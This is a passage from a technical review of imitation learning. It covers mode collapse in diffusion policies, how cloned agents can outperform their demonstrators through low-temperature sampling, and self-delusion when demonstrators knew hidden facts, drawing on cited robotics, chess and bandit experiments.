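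The researchers also ran a physical test with a surgical robot and a model abdomen. The robot had to grasp a piece of bowel without touching a sensitive area in the middle. The operator grasped to one side of that area in 45 demonstrations and to the other side in another 45. Each policy then made 20 attempts.

The regression policy grasped the sensitive area all 20 times. Flow matching succeeded 19 times and used both sides equally often, and a variational policy succeeded 17 times. Another latent-code policy had collapsed to one side and also succeeded 17 times. On this task, collapse did far less damage than the regression policy's averaging, because the collapsed policy followed only half the demonstrations but those showed a safe way to do the task.

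Machado and Antonelo found a similar advantage on Claw, a test of predictions with several valid answers. They added a regression loss to a diffusion policy, but only during training. The resulting policy's error was 85% lower than plain regression's and about 10% lower than an ordinary diffusion policy's.

### Collapse despite balanced demonstrations

Chi and colleagues presented the ability to represent several modes as a key advantage of diffusion. Their example was Push-T, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. From one position, the robot can go around the block on either side. They reported that their policy learned both routes and kept to one in each attempt.

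Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, tested this more strictly. They started the block 180 degrees from its target orientation, so turning it clockwise or counterclockwise was equally good. Every training batch paired each demonstration with its mirror image, so one direction appeared exactly as often as the other. They trained ten diffusion policies that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, and ran each one 50 times.

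All ten policies collapsed toward turning the block in a single direction. On average, a policy chose its preferred direction in 97.6% of attempts, and eight of the ten never used the other. The preferred direction varied with the random seed, so neither the data nor the shape of the task explains it. Chance events in training determined whom each policy imitated. The collapse grew more severe as training went on, so whether researchers see both modes may depend on when they test a policy.

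The diffusion method itself does not require a policy to imitate only a few demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues calculated the ideal denoising step directly from the demonstrations, without training a network. This calculation produced both demonstrated directions about equally often. From 256 random starting points, it produced actions resembling 174 different demonstrated sequences, whereas the trained policies produced actions resembling 2.6 on average.

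In their explanation, ordinary training pairs actions and noise at random, so very similar noisy inputs can come from actions that turn in opposite directions, and the best prediction is an average. As the noise shrinks, the network must switch from this average to two distinct answers. If it learns too gradual a switch, a small accidental bias can send every starting point to the same side. At the noise level where the directions begin to separate, the trained networks responded to the difference only 5.6% as strongly as the ideal calculation did. This is the lack of steepness that Datres and colleagues warn about with their bound, although the measurement alone does not prove that random pairing causes it.

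Changing the pairing did help. For each batch, the researchers matched actions with noise samples so that the total distance between partners was as small as possible, and similar actions therefore tended to get similar noise. In Push-T, the less common direction rose from 2.4% to 35% of attempts. In two tasks with four modes each, ordinary diffusion never produced one of the modes, and the new pairing raised that mode's share to 16% in one task and 11% in the other. In two tests on a humanoid robot, the robot went from always using the same hand to using each hand equally often. Each of these two tests used only one trained policy per method.

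Restoring the modes sometimes lowered the success rate. In an object-rotation task, overall success fell from 87% to 73%, and the restored mode succeeded only 40% of the time. On the humanoid, success fell from 75% to 60% in one task and from 100% to 90% in the other. In Push-T, the score hardly changed, going from 95.2% to 95.4%. The usual score had not shown that the original policies failed to reproduce the behavior in half their demonstrations.

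For a single task, collapse may be desirable if the remaining mode is good. Low-temperature sampling is meant to favor the most likely actions. But in the Push-T experiment the choice of direction was random, and the method has no way to favor the better demonstrator if one direction were worse.

### Whether multimodality explains the success of these policies

Chi and colleagues reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods across 15 tasks. Many researchers attributed the improvement to the ability to represent several modes. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Much Ado About Noising* that this ability had little to do with the improvement.

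One study compared flow matching with regression on 28 common benchmarks. Unlike earlier studies, it used the same modern network designs for both methods. Flow matching was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that require high precision, such as inserting one part into another. On Push-T, the standard example of a task with several modes, the two performed about equally well.

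Pan and colleagues then tested whether the flow policies depended on separate modes. They drw 64 actions for each state and executed the average, which should sharply lower success if the actions belong to different modes. Success fell only from 97% to 95% in Push-T, from 99% to 97% in a simulated kitchen, and from 80% to 76% in a task of assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it. The sampled actions also formed a single cluster, even in states chosen for their ambiguity, and in Push-T they all went to the same side.

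Given the result of Zhang and colleagues, a policy whose actions all go to one side may have learned from data with one mode, or it may have collapsed to one of several modes in the data. The averaging test therefore shows that the trained policies did not rely on several modes, but it cannot show that the demonstrators agreed.

In another experiment, Pan and colleagues removed the disagreement from the data. They made new demonstrations for the tool-hanging task by running a trained flow policy with its starting noise fixed at zero, so that it always did the same thing in the same state. Flow matching still beat regression, by 72% to 64%, so something other than multimodality must explain part of its advantage. But the gap had been more than twice as large with the original human demonstrations (78% to 58%), and the researchers accept that some hidden multimodality may have contributed to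 it. The size of that contribution is uncertain because the new demonstrations probably differed from the human ones in other ways too.

Their strongest evidence is a two-step policy. The first step predicts an action from the state, and the second improves that prediction. In training, the second step learns from demonstrated actions with noise added, but the policy acts without randomness, so it can produce only one action in a given state. It still matched flow matching across the benchmarks. On the long tasks of LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with written instructions, it succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for flow matching and 78.0% for regression. Neither the added noise nor the second step was enough on its own.

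Pan and colleagues attribute the benefit to how the policies act after small errors. When they pushed the robot slightly off the demonstrated path, the flow and two-step policies chose actions closer to what demonstrators had done nearby than the regression policy did. The three methods were about equally accurate on demonstrations held back from training. Why gradual refinement has this effect remains unexplained.

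For 1,000 states in each dataset, Datres and colleagues found similar states in other demonstrations and counted the separate groups, or modes, among the action sequences that followed. The method recovered the correct numbers in their navigation tasks. On five standard simulated benchmarks, the average ranged from 1.01 to 1.23 modes per state, depending on the benchmark and the length of the sequences. The estimate for Push-T was 1.07 for sequences of 10 actions and 1.005 for 30. For the bowel-grasping data, which contained two strategies, the estimates were 1.47 and 2.27.

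Regression did well on most of these benchmarks. It completed 1.99 of 2 goals in a block-pushing task and produced about 34 action sequences per second on average, compared with 6 for flow matching. But policies that can represent several modes sometimes did better, even where the data had few modes. In Push-T, flow matching scored 0.83 and regression scored 0.72. On Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks, the best variational policy reached 74%, compared with 58% for regression and 34% for flow matching. The number of modes is unlikely to explain such uneven results.

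### Whether the benchmarks resemble data from many demonstrators

The average number of modes per state can be close to one even when demonstrators disagree in the states that matter most. If they choose between two routes in 5% of states and agree everywhere else, the average is 1.05, but the choice in those few states determines the rest of the attempt. Jia and colleagues make this point about junctions. Their policy learns to add more noise where similar recent movements led to different actions, and less elsewhere, because unnecessary noise slows learning. In tests on real robots, its average success rate was 16.67% higher than that of ordinary flow matching.

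Conflicts also show up only when the data contain several examples of nearly the same state. Pan and colleagues suggest that such examples are rare in their benchmarks, because each observation consists of many numbers and there are few demonstrations (206 in the Push-T dataset). In such sparse data, a driver who passes the tree on the left and one who passes it on the right will usually have started from slightly different positions. A regression policy can then learn to swerve left from one position and right from the other, without averaging the two.

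Even a policy with no randomness can imitate different people at different times. In a simulated kitchen where demonstrators did several jobs in varying orders, Pan and colleagues found that regression produced about as many different orders as flow matching over 1,000 attempts. Small differences in the situation could determine the order, even if the demonstrators had paid no attention to them.

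Pooling more people's recordings could make conflicting actions more or less of a problem. If the new demonstrators work in new places, they add new states and few conflicts. If they all repeat the same task from the same starting position, their recordings fill the gaps between existing ones, and the policy is less able to distinguish people by accidental details. The bowel-grasping data had only 90 demonstrations, but the policy's input was just four numbers, which gave the instrument's position and whether the gripper was open. Many demonstrations therefore looked alike at the start, and regression failed completely.

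Some evidence comes from benchmarks with several operators. When trained on multiple people's recordings of a task in which two arms transport an object, Pan and colleagues' two-step policy succeeded in 46% of attempts on average, and flow matching in 40%. A policy limited to one action per state therefore did no worse on these pooled data. But people can differ in speed and skill without choosing incompatible routes, and results from one task may not hold with hundreds of operators. Datres and colleagues leave open whether large collections of real robot data are as free of conflict as the simulated benchmarks, and Pan and colleagues leave open how much multimodality appears when one policy learns many tasks.

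Most benchmarks also accept any successful method, so they do not penalize a policy for losing the alternatives. The loss becomes apparent when circumstances change, such as when a fallen branch blocks the left side of the tree. A policy that learned only to swerve left may then have no usable response, even though 30% of the drivers passed on the right.

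## How a cloned agent can outperform its demonstrators

A clone that reproduces the state-weighted mixture earns a weighted average of its demonstrators' returns, so it cannot outperform the best of them. Yet some cloned programs do outperform everyone in their training data. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *Transcendence* and showed that it can come from how an agent picks its actions after training.

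### Why plain imitation is not enough

In their setting, k experts face the same inputs, such as chess positions, and a randomly chosen expert answers each one. A reward function scores the answers. Let R(f) be the average reward of a policy f on a set of test inputs, and let f₁, …, f_k be the experts' policies. The trained policy f̂ achieves transcendence if

R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

Beating the average expert does not count.

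Because every expert has the same weight on every input, the state-weighted mixture is here the plain average of the experts' policies. The expected reward of a random choice is the average of the rewards it may bring, so

R(f̂) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

The clone can tie with the best expert only if all the experts are equally good. The argument also holds for unequal weights, as long as each expert's weight is the same on every input. It doesn't hold if experts concentrate on different inputs, a case that Zhang and colleagues left for later work.

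### Low temperature as a vote

An agent does not have to act on the probabilities exactly as it learned them. Low-temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

π_τ(a | s) = π(a | s)^(1/τ) / Σ_b π(b | s)^(1/τ)

A temperature τ of 1 changes nothing. As τ approaches zero, the agent always takes the likeliest action, which is called greedy sampling. (The proofs in *Transcendence* use a slightly different formula with the same limit.)

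Suppose that the right move in a chess position has probability 0.40 and ten wrong moves have 0.06 each. With τ = 0.5, the formula squares these probabilities and rescales the results to sum to 1. The right move's square is 0.16 and the wrong moves' squares add up to 0.036, so the right move's probability rises to 0.16 / 0.196, or about 0.82. If instead one tempting mistake has probability 0.45 and the other nine wrong moves share the remaining 0.15 equally, the mistake's probability rises to about 0.55 and the right move's only to about 0.44.

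| Temperature | Right move, scattered mistakes | Right move, one shared mistake | The shared mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 44% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 99.5% | 38% | 62% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Even when the demonstrators share a mistake, a moderately low temperature helps slightly because it removes the rare blunders. At a temperature near zero, the agent makes the shared mistake every time.

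If each demonstrator always makes the same move in a given position, the learned probabilities are each move's share of the vote, and greedy sampling picks the move with the most votes. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, although a move can win with well under half the votes.

The vote can succeed where a greedy copy of any one person would fail. Suppose two experts each make the right move 40% of the time. The rest of the time, one makes mistake A and the other makes mistake B. A greedy copy of either expert would always make that expert's mistake. In the pooled data, the right move appears 40% of the time and each mistake 30%, so the greedy clone always makes the right move.

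A clone can outperform even a single demonstrator if the demonstrator's errors are random. Zhang and colleagues consider an expert who answers at random with probability ρ and optimally otherwise. For any ρ below 1, the optimal answer is still the most likely one, so greedy sampling removes the errors. They also consider experts who are each perfect on their own part of the inputs and guess on the rest. With five such experts, inputs divided equally among them, and ten possible answers, each expert is right 28% of the time, and so is a clone at temperature 1. The greedy clone is always right, because the four experts who guess on a given input spread their guesses evenly over the ten answers, which leaves the correct answer the most likely.

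The votes are weighted as in the mixture, so novices can outvote experts. With equal numbers of demonstrations from experts and novices, the cup robot lets go of a tipped cup 67% of the time, and at low temperature it would let go every time. Low temperature might also make it tip fewer cups, if tipping results from an unusual movement, so its overall success could go up or down.

### The chess experiment

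Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on games from the website Lichess. They trained three 50-million-parameter transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. One was trained on games by players rated up to 1000, one on players up to 1300 and one on players up to 1500. Each model received a game as a string of characters and predicted the next character. Its input never included the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

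The researchers then rated each model through 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. These two models outperformed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players.

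To see where the improvement came from, the researchers took 100 low-temperature games by the first model and compared each move with 100 alternatives sampled at temperature 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the average chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%. Most of the gain came from a few positions, where it could exceed five percentage points. This fits the idea that the vote removes occasional blunders at critical moments.

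They attribute the third model's result to less diverse data. A player rated 1000 may play like a noisy version of a player rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 need not play like a noisy version of one rated 2000. To measure diversity, they took a million games from each dataset and calculated the entropy of the moves in positions that occurred more than 100 times. Moves varied most in the dataset of players rated up to 1000 and least in the dataset that went up to 1500.

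The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Common positions come mainly from openings and endgames, and entropy does not distinguish scattered mistakes from a variety of good moves. None of the three models went far beyond 1500, which might also be because a model of this size can play only so well without the board as input.

Abreu and colleagues simulated the demonstrators, which gave them more control over the errors. They built a network of facts about fictional people and places and gave each simulated source a partly wrong copy. They created each error by replacing the correct item with a random one of the same type, such as another country. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model, on paragraphs the sources generated.

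With 100 sources that each had 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the sources. On a typical question, about 20 sources agree on the right answer, while the other 80 give many different wrong answers. With only five sources, all of them would be wrong on about a third of the facts.

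### Shared mistakes

People's mistakes are often less independent than this. CSSLab (2020), a research group at the University of Toronto, trained nine versions of a chess program called Maia, each to predict the moves of players in a narrow rating band. Even when a player made a terrible mistake, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicted that exact move more than 25% of the time. It could not have done so if weak play were good play mixed with random blunders.

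Each version of Maia also plays better than the players it learned from. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare the 1100 version to a committee of players rated 1100, whose individual mistakes average out. Maia still makes many human-like blunders, presumably ones that much of the committee would make. In one position, the models predict that players rated below about 1500 will choose a tempting wrong move, so a vote among those players would choose it too.

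*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that takes the players' ratings as an input, which restricts the vote to players of similar strength. This version predicted the player's move in 57.1% of positions, more than any earlier model. An agent that always played the predicted move would still differ from the individual player in over 40% of positions.

Mistakes also cluster in particular positions. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) studied positions with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out perfect play. It found that the difficulty of the position predicted blunders better than the player's skill or remaining time did. But players who go wrong in the same position may choose different wrong moves, in which case the right move can still be the most common choice.

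The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that even when voters share mistakes, a majority vote errs at most twice as often as the average voter, because at least half of the votes must be wrong for the result to be wrong. Suppose three voters are each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 10.4%. If exactly two of them are wrong whenever any of them is, the majority is wrong on 30%.

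Separate language models can make strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) reports that a vote among three models beat the best of the three in only 9.98% of combinations. A vote is unlikely to beat its best member if the others are much weaker, and a clone is likewise unlikely to outperform one excellent demonstrator among many poor ones.

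### Selection and generalization

A clone can also outperform its experts if each writes more about the subject they know best. Abreu and colleagues call this "skill selection", and they call the effect of the vote "skill denoising". Skill selection does not require a low temperature. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If the lawyer writes 80% of the legal text and the cryptographer writes 80% of the cryptography text, a clone at temperature 1 scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%.

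For two experts a and b, let r_a(x) and r_b(x) be their expected rewards on question x, and let g(a | x) and g(b | x) be their shares of the data on it. Abreu and colleagues' condition for beating both experts, that the better one on a question contributes more of the data on average, is then

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

To beat expert a, the clone must gain on average from the answers it takes from b, so E[g(b | x) (r_b(x) − r_a(x))] must be positive. To beat b, the same must hold with a and b exchanged, and adding the two inequalities gives the condition. The condition does not guarantee that the clone beats both experts, because it is also met when a is better on every question and writes most of the text, and in that case b's answers make the clone worse than a.

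In the experiment on selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 topics. Even when each source had only 1% or 10% of all facts right, a model trained on enough sources reached nearly perfect accuracy, as long as the sources wrote mostly about what they knew. Selection might therefore help with shared misconceptions, if the people who hold them write less on the subject. But Abreu and colleagues seem to have chosen each source's errors separately, so the experiment does not test this directly. Beliaev and colleagues also obtained policies better than the best demonstrator by explicitly estimating each person's skill.

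Skill generalization means answering questions that no single source could answer. One source might provide a person's employer, and another the country that employer is in. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts, each combining facts from a single source. The model then answered 34% of two-step questions that required two sources, compared with a baseline of 20%. Rephrasing the single facts in varied ways raised this to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised accuracy to over 60%, because each step is then a question that some source can answer.

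### Robots and long tasks

With continuous commands, demonstrators rarely choose exactly the same action, so a vote has to count similar actions together. In *KDPE*, Rosasco, Ceola and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 short movements from a diffusion policy at each decision and executed the one with the most close neighbors. Average success on a set of simulated tasks rose from 84.9% with ordinary sampling from the same policy to 88.2%. Choosing the most isolated movement instead lowered it to 71.6%. These comparisons do not include the human operators, so they do not establish transcendence.

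*ABC* (2022) describes a related test with a simulated hopping robot. The researchers added 100 trajectories of random actions to 200 from a trained expert. In states that appeared in both sets, this shifted the average action but not the most common action. Ordinary cloning failed on the combined data, but a method designed to find the most common action did not.

Averaging can also help if the middle of the demonstrated actions is a good action. *AI-Guided Molecular Simulations in VR* (2024) describes an experiment by Madirolas and colleagues in which people traced shapes on a touchscreen. The combined movement of many people had an error two to five times lower than individual movements and was more accurate than over 99% of them. Combining one person's repeated attempts did not have this effect, presumably because the attempts shared that person's bias. A policy trained with squared error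 would learn such an average, so the averaging that steers a car into a tree would help here.

Noise is much harder to remove in long tasks. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, studied an expert whose action at each step comes from a noise source with probability η. A demonstration of H steps is free of noise with probability (1 − η)^H. For η = 0.2 and 31 steps, that probability is about one in a thousand, so the data contain very few examples of how to finish a task that has gone well so far. The researchers proved that the number of demonstrations needed to match the noise-free expert can grow exponentially with H, even if the learner knows exactly what the noise is like.

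In one experiment, models had to add 31 numbers step by step, keeping only the remainder after division by seven. The expert had a 20% chance of making an error at each token (a word or symbol), and produced only noise after its first error. The cloned models learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the expert.

In another experiment, a small language model imitated a larger one that sampled its answers to school math problems at a temperature of 4. Such a high temperature flattens the probabilities but does not change which token is most likely. A perfect clone with greedy sampling would therefore have given the same answers as the larger model with greedy sampling, but the actual clone stayed at 0% accuracy.

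The researchers had more success when the student acted greedily and the noisy teacher labeled the states the student reached, much as in DAgger. On the addition task, the student reached perfect accuracy despite the noise. On the math problems, one of two versions made progress.

### When demonstrators have different goals

Transcendence assumes a single reward for judging every demonstrator. If demonstrators want different things, an unusual action may not be an error, but low-temperature sampling removes it anyway. In each state, the agent pursues the aim with the most weight in the data. If 60% of the recordings come from operators who want to finish quickly and 40% from operators who want to avoid spills, the robot will hurry wherever the two aims conflict, even if a spill would be far worse than a delay.

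The winning aim can also change during an episode. Suppose that in 40% of demonstrations, the demonstrator fills the cup with water and then stands it on the tray. In another 35% the demonstrator leaves the cup empty, and in the remaining 25% wipes it dry. In both cases, the cup then goes upside down on the rack. As in the earlier example, the camera cannot show whether the cup is full at the second step.

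The most common first action is filling the cup, at 40%, and the most common second action is turning it over, at 60%. At temperature 1, the clone fills a cup and then turns it over in 24% of episodes. At low temperature it does so every time, although no demonstrator did. A memory of the first step would again prevent this. The chess models have such a memory, because their input is the whole game so far.

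## How the agent's past actions change whom it imitates

Many policies receive earlier states and actions as input along with the current state, so the agent's past behavior affects which demonstrator it imitates next. This keeps each episode consistent if the demonstrators differ only in style or skill. But it can make the agent act on a false assumption about the world if a demonstrator knew something that the agent cannot observe.

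### Inferring the demonstrator from the history

Let hₜ be the history at step t, meaning all the states and actions so far, including the current state sₜ. Suppose that each demonstrator i follows a policy πᵢ(a | s), and that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it. As before, wᵢ is demonstrator i's share of the demonstrations. By Bayes' rule, the probability p(i | hₜ) that a recording with this history came from demonstrator i is proportional to

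wᵢ × πᵢ(a₁ | s₁) × … × πᵢ(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)

The probabilities of moving from one state to the next are the same for every demonstrator, so they cancel. With unlimited data, the cloned policy is

π(a | hₜ) = Σᵢ p(i | hₜ) πᵢ(a | sₜ)

Suppose two operators supply equal amounts of a robot's training data, and one grips a cup by the handle 80% of the time and the other 20%. The robot grips its first cup by the handle with probability 50%. If it does, the first operator's weight rises to 80%, and the probability that the robot grips the next cup by the handle rises to 68%. After two handle grips, the weight is 94% and the probability is 76%. A chance choice at the start therefore makes the robot more likely to follow one operator's habits.

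Over a whole episode, this is equivalent to drawing one demonstrator at the start and staying with them. The probability of each action is a ratio of two sums. The numerator adds up wᵢ πᵢ(a₁ | s₁) … πᵢ(aₜ | sₜ) over the demonstrators, and the denominator is the same sum without the last factor. In the product over T steps, each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves

π(a₁ | h₁) × … × π(a_T | h_T) = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(a₁ | s₁) × … × πᵢ(a_T | s_T)

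The right-hand side is the probability that an agent takes the same actions if it picks demonstrator i with probability wᵢ and imitates that person to the end. Game theory has a general version of this result, in which a player who remembers everything can replace one random choice among complete plans with random choices at each decision.

Differences in skill work the same way. In the cup example with equal numbers of expert and novice demonstrations, a tipped cup raises the novices' weight to 95%. If the robot then straightens the cup, their weight falls only to 86%, because experts so rarely tip cups. The robot will therefore act mostly like a novice for the rest of the episode. An accident caused by an error in the network has the same effect as one copied from a novice.

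With or without memory, the ideal clone's average return is the weighted average of the demonstrators' returns. In Mandlekar and colleagues' experiment, the policy with a memory improved when they added the Worse operators' demonstrations. Consistency cannot fully explain this improvement, because an agent that stayed with one operator would still have imitated a Worse one half the time.

### When the demonstrator knew something the agent does not

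In these examples the agent's inference cannot be wrong, because only its own choices determine whose style the episode follows. The inference can be wrong if the hidden variable is a fact about the world.

Suppose that half the cups are full, and that the operator can see which ones but the robot's camera cannot. The operator moves quickly with 85% of empty cups and 5% of full ones, so in the recordings, 94% of the cups that the operator first moved quickly are empty. The robot's first movement is fast 45% of the time, whether or not the cup is full. After a fast first movement, the chance that the cup is full is still 50%, but a clone with a memory acts as if the cup had a 94% chance of being empty, and its next movement is fast with probability 81%.

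Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this error self-delusion. The agent treats its own action as evidence of something only the demonstrator knew. Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that someone opens. A model of the expert's behavior that does not observe θ correctly predicts each box with probability 1/2. Once the expert has opened a box, the model also correctly predicts the prize:

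P(θ = a | a) = 1, so P(prize | a) = 1

If the model itself picks a box at random, the same formulas still give a prize a probability of 1, whichever box it picks. The correct probability is 1/2.

The error comes from conditioning on the action, which means considering only the cases in the data where the expert took it. In those cases the location of the prize caused the choice. An intervention, written do(a), sets the action by some other means and so cuts the link from θ to a. The choice of box then carries no information about the prize:

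P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1/2

Here θ is a confounder because it influences both the expert's action and the outcome. If the agent observes θ, conditioning and intervening give the same prediction.

The right calculation depends on what causes what. In the earlier example of the tray and the drying rack, a robot that remembers filling a cup has good reason to put it on the tray, because its own action made the cup full. If the cup was already full when the robot arrived, the robot's actions are not evidence that it was full. Both situations could produce the same recordings, so the data alone may not be enough to tell which applies.

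### The conditional and interventional policies

Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, compare two policies for an agent with a memory. They assume that the hidden fact θ stays the same throughout an episode. Let π(a | s, θ) be the policy of an expert who knows it. The conditional policy weights each possible value of θ by

p(θ) × Πₖ P(sₖ₊₁ | sₖ, aₖ, θ) π(aₖ | sₖ, θ)

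and the interventional policy weights it by

p(θ) × Πₖ P(sₖ₊₁ | sₖ, aₖ, θ)

Πₖ means the product over all earlier steps. Each policy rescales its weights to add up to one, then uses them to average the expert's action probabilities. The policies differ only in the factor π(aₖ | sₖ, θ), through which the conditional policy uses its own past actions as evidence. The interventional policy uses only the world's responses as evidence.

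Ordinary cloning with a memory produces the conditional policy, because that policy best predicts the expert's next action in the recordings. Ortega and colleagues point out that the interventional policy is equivalent to Thompson sampling, a method for learning by trial and error. At each step, the agent draws a value of θ from its current beliefs, does what the expert would do if that value were true, and updates its beliefs based on the result.

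The interventional formula is wrong for differences in style. The world's responses carry no information about whose style the agent is following, so each demonstrator's weight would stay at wᵢ for the whole episode. The agent would in effect draw a new demonstrator at every step, which is the fixed average of policies that fails in the dishwashing and vacuuming example. With several informed demonstrators, a better agent would draw one of them at the start and then follow the interventional policy for that person. It would treat its own actions as evidence of whose habits it was following, but not of what was in the cup.

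### A bandit with five arms

A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot-machine levers, or arms, with different chances of paying out. Vuorio and colleagues use an example from Ortega and colleagues with five arms, where one good arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is good and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The agent does not know which arm is good, so on its first turn it pulls each with probability 20%.

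Suppose it pulls arm 1 and gets nothing. The conditional policy compares how often an expert would have produced this result. If arm 1 is good, the probability is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. If another particular arm is good, it is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. There are four such arms, so the conditional policy gives arm 1 a chance of

0.15 / (0.15 + 4 × 0.075) = 33%

of being the good one. The correct figure leaves out the expert's choice:

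0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 7.7%

The failure should have made arm 1 seem less likely to be good, but the conditional policy's estimate of that probability rises from 20% to 33%. The chance of pulling arm 1 again is 0.6 times the probability that it is good plus 0.1 times the probability that it is bad. The table also gives the figures for a first pull that pays out.

| Result of pulling arm 1 | Policy | Chance that arm 1 is good | Chance of pulling it again |
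|---|---|---|---|
| No payout | Conditional | 33% | 27% |
| No payout | Interventional | 7.7% | 14% |
| Payout | Conditional | 82% | 51% |
| Payout | Interventional | 43% | 31% |

Further failures make the error worse. An expert pulls the good arm six times as often as any given bad one, so each pull of arm 1 multiplies the odds that it is the good arm by six. A failure divides those odds by only three, so each failed pull doubles them. The conditional policy gives arm 1 a 50% chance of being good after two failures in a row and an 89% chance after five.

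Ortega and colleagues ran each policy three times, for 20 rounds each. The conditional policy settled on the good arm once and on a bad arm twice. In one run it pulled a bad arm 19 times, although that arm gave a reward only five times. The interventional policy tried more arms early, and in all three runs it pulled the good arm in at least four of the last five rounds.

An agent stuck on arm 3 still imitates faithfully in one sense, since it acts like an expert who knows that arm 3 is good. But an expert who knew the truth about this episode would not keep choosing arm 3.

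In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) tested a harder case in which the expert pulls the good arm 80% of the time and the feedback is wrong 30% of the time. Even after 2,000 pulls, the conditional policy picked the good arm only 20% of the time, which an agent with no memory would match by pulling arms at random. The interventional policy reached the expert's 80%.

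### When the error fades and when it persists

In this kind of bandit, the agent can stay stuck on a bad arm if a pull multiplies the arm's odds by more than a failure divides them. Counting the occasional payouts and the agent's occasional pulls of other arms gives the same threshold. If the expert favors the good arm by six to one, the agent eventually escapes when the feedback is right more than six times out of seven, or about 86% of the time. In the example from Swamy and colleagues, the expert favors the good arm by 16 to one, so the feedback would have to be right more than 94% of the time.

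Swamy and colleagues found such sharp boundaries when they varied the noise in the expert's actions and in the feedback. Near a boundary, a slight change in either noise level could determine whether the clone eventually matched its expert. Making the expert less reliable helped the clone cope with noisier feedback, because the expert's actions then revealed less about the good arm.

More generally, the error is small if the agent's observations reveal the hidden fact. If the camera shows the water in the cup, or an arm sensor weighs the cup as soon as the robot lifts it, the robot's own speed adds little evidence. For this reason, Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many domains.

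The error is large if the expert's actions depend almost deterministically on the fact while the agent's observations give only noisy evidence of it. It can also be large if the fact always affects the expert's behavior but affects the agent's observations only in certain places. Vuorio and colleagues give the example of drivers who slow down after hearing a forecast of ice. A cloned car without the forecast may treat its own high speed as evidence that the road is clear, and it may observe no sign of ice until it has to brake.

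The effect also appears in tasks with richer observations. Swamy and colleagues trained a simulated running robot to imitate an expert that knew the target speed, while the robot observed only whether it was above or below that speed. Giving the cloned policy a memory of five steps lowered its performance, even though the robot needs past observations to work out the target. In a second task, a four-legged robot learned the target speed only after 200 steps, and adding memory again lowered the cloned policy's performance. Part of the loss may come from the policy copying its previous action, which it can also learn to do for other reasons.

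Vuorio and colleagues reached a similar result with three simulated tasks. In each task, the expert knew something that could vary between episodes: whether the controls for a lunar lander's side engines were swapped, a running robot's target speed, or a four-legged robot's destination. Cloned policies that had a memory but lacked this information did much worse than otherwise identical policies that were given it. The researchers generated new expert demonstrations throughout training to rule out a shortage of data as the cause.

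The same reasoning applies to text. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In its training text, people who named a paper's author often knew who wrote it, so the model may treat its own guess as evidence that Maxwell is the author and repeat the claim with more confidence.

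### Asking the expert

A direct remedy is to ask the expert what to do in situations the agent has created. In the procedure of Ortega and colleagues, the expert knows the hidden fact. At each step, the agent predicts the expert's action and then acts. The expert says what they would have done, and the agent trains on this answer with the usual logarithmic loss. The episode continues from the agent's action.

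After many episodes with different hidden facts, the agent has learned which answer to expect after each history of its own actions and their results. It chose those actions without seeing the hidden fact, so they carry no extra information about it. The best prediction therefore treats only the results as evidence about the fact, as the interventional policy does.

This is close to DAgger, but DAgger addresses distribution shift, which would do no harm if the agent predicted the expert perfectly in every state. The bias from a hidden fact remains however much data the agent has and however flexible its model is.

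Recordings alone cannot replace the expert's answers. Suppose a recording begins with the expert opening box 1, but the agent chooses box 2. The recording does not show what would have happened after opening box 2. Another recording that begins with box 2 does not help, because the prize may have been somewhere else in that episode. Ortega and colleagues emphasize that this problem would remain even if the data contained every possible sequence. Solving it would require an assumption about the hidden fact and its effects.

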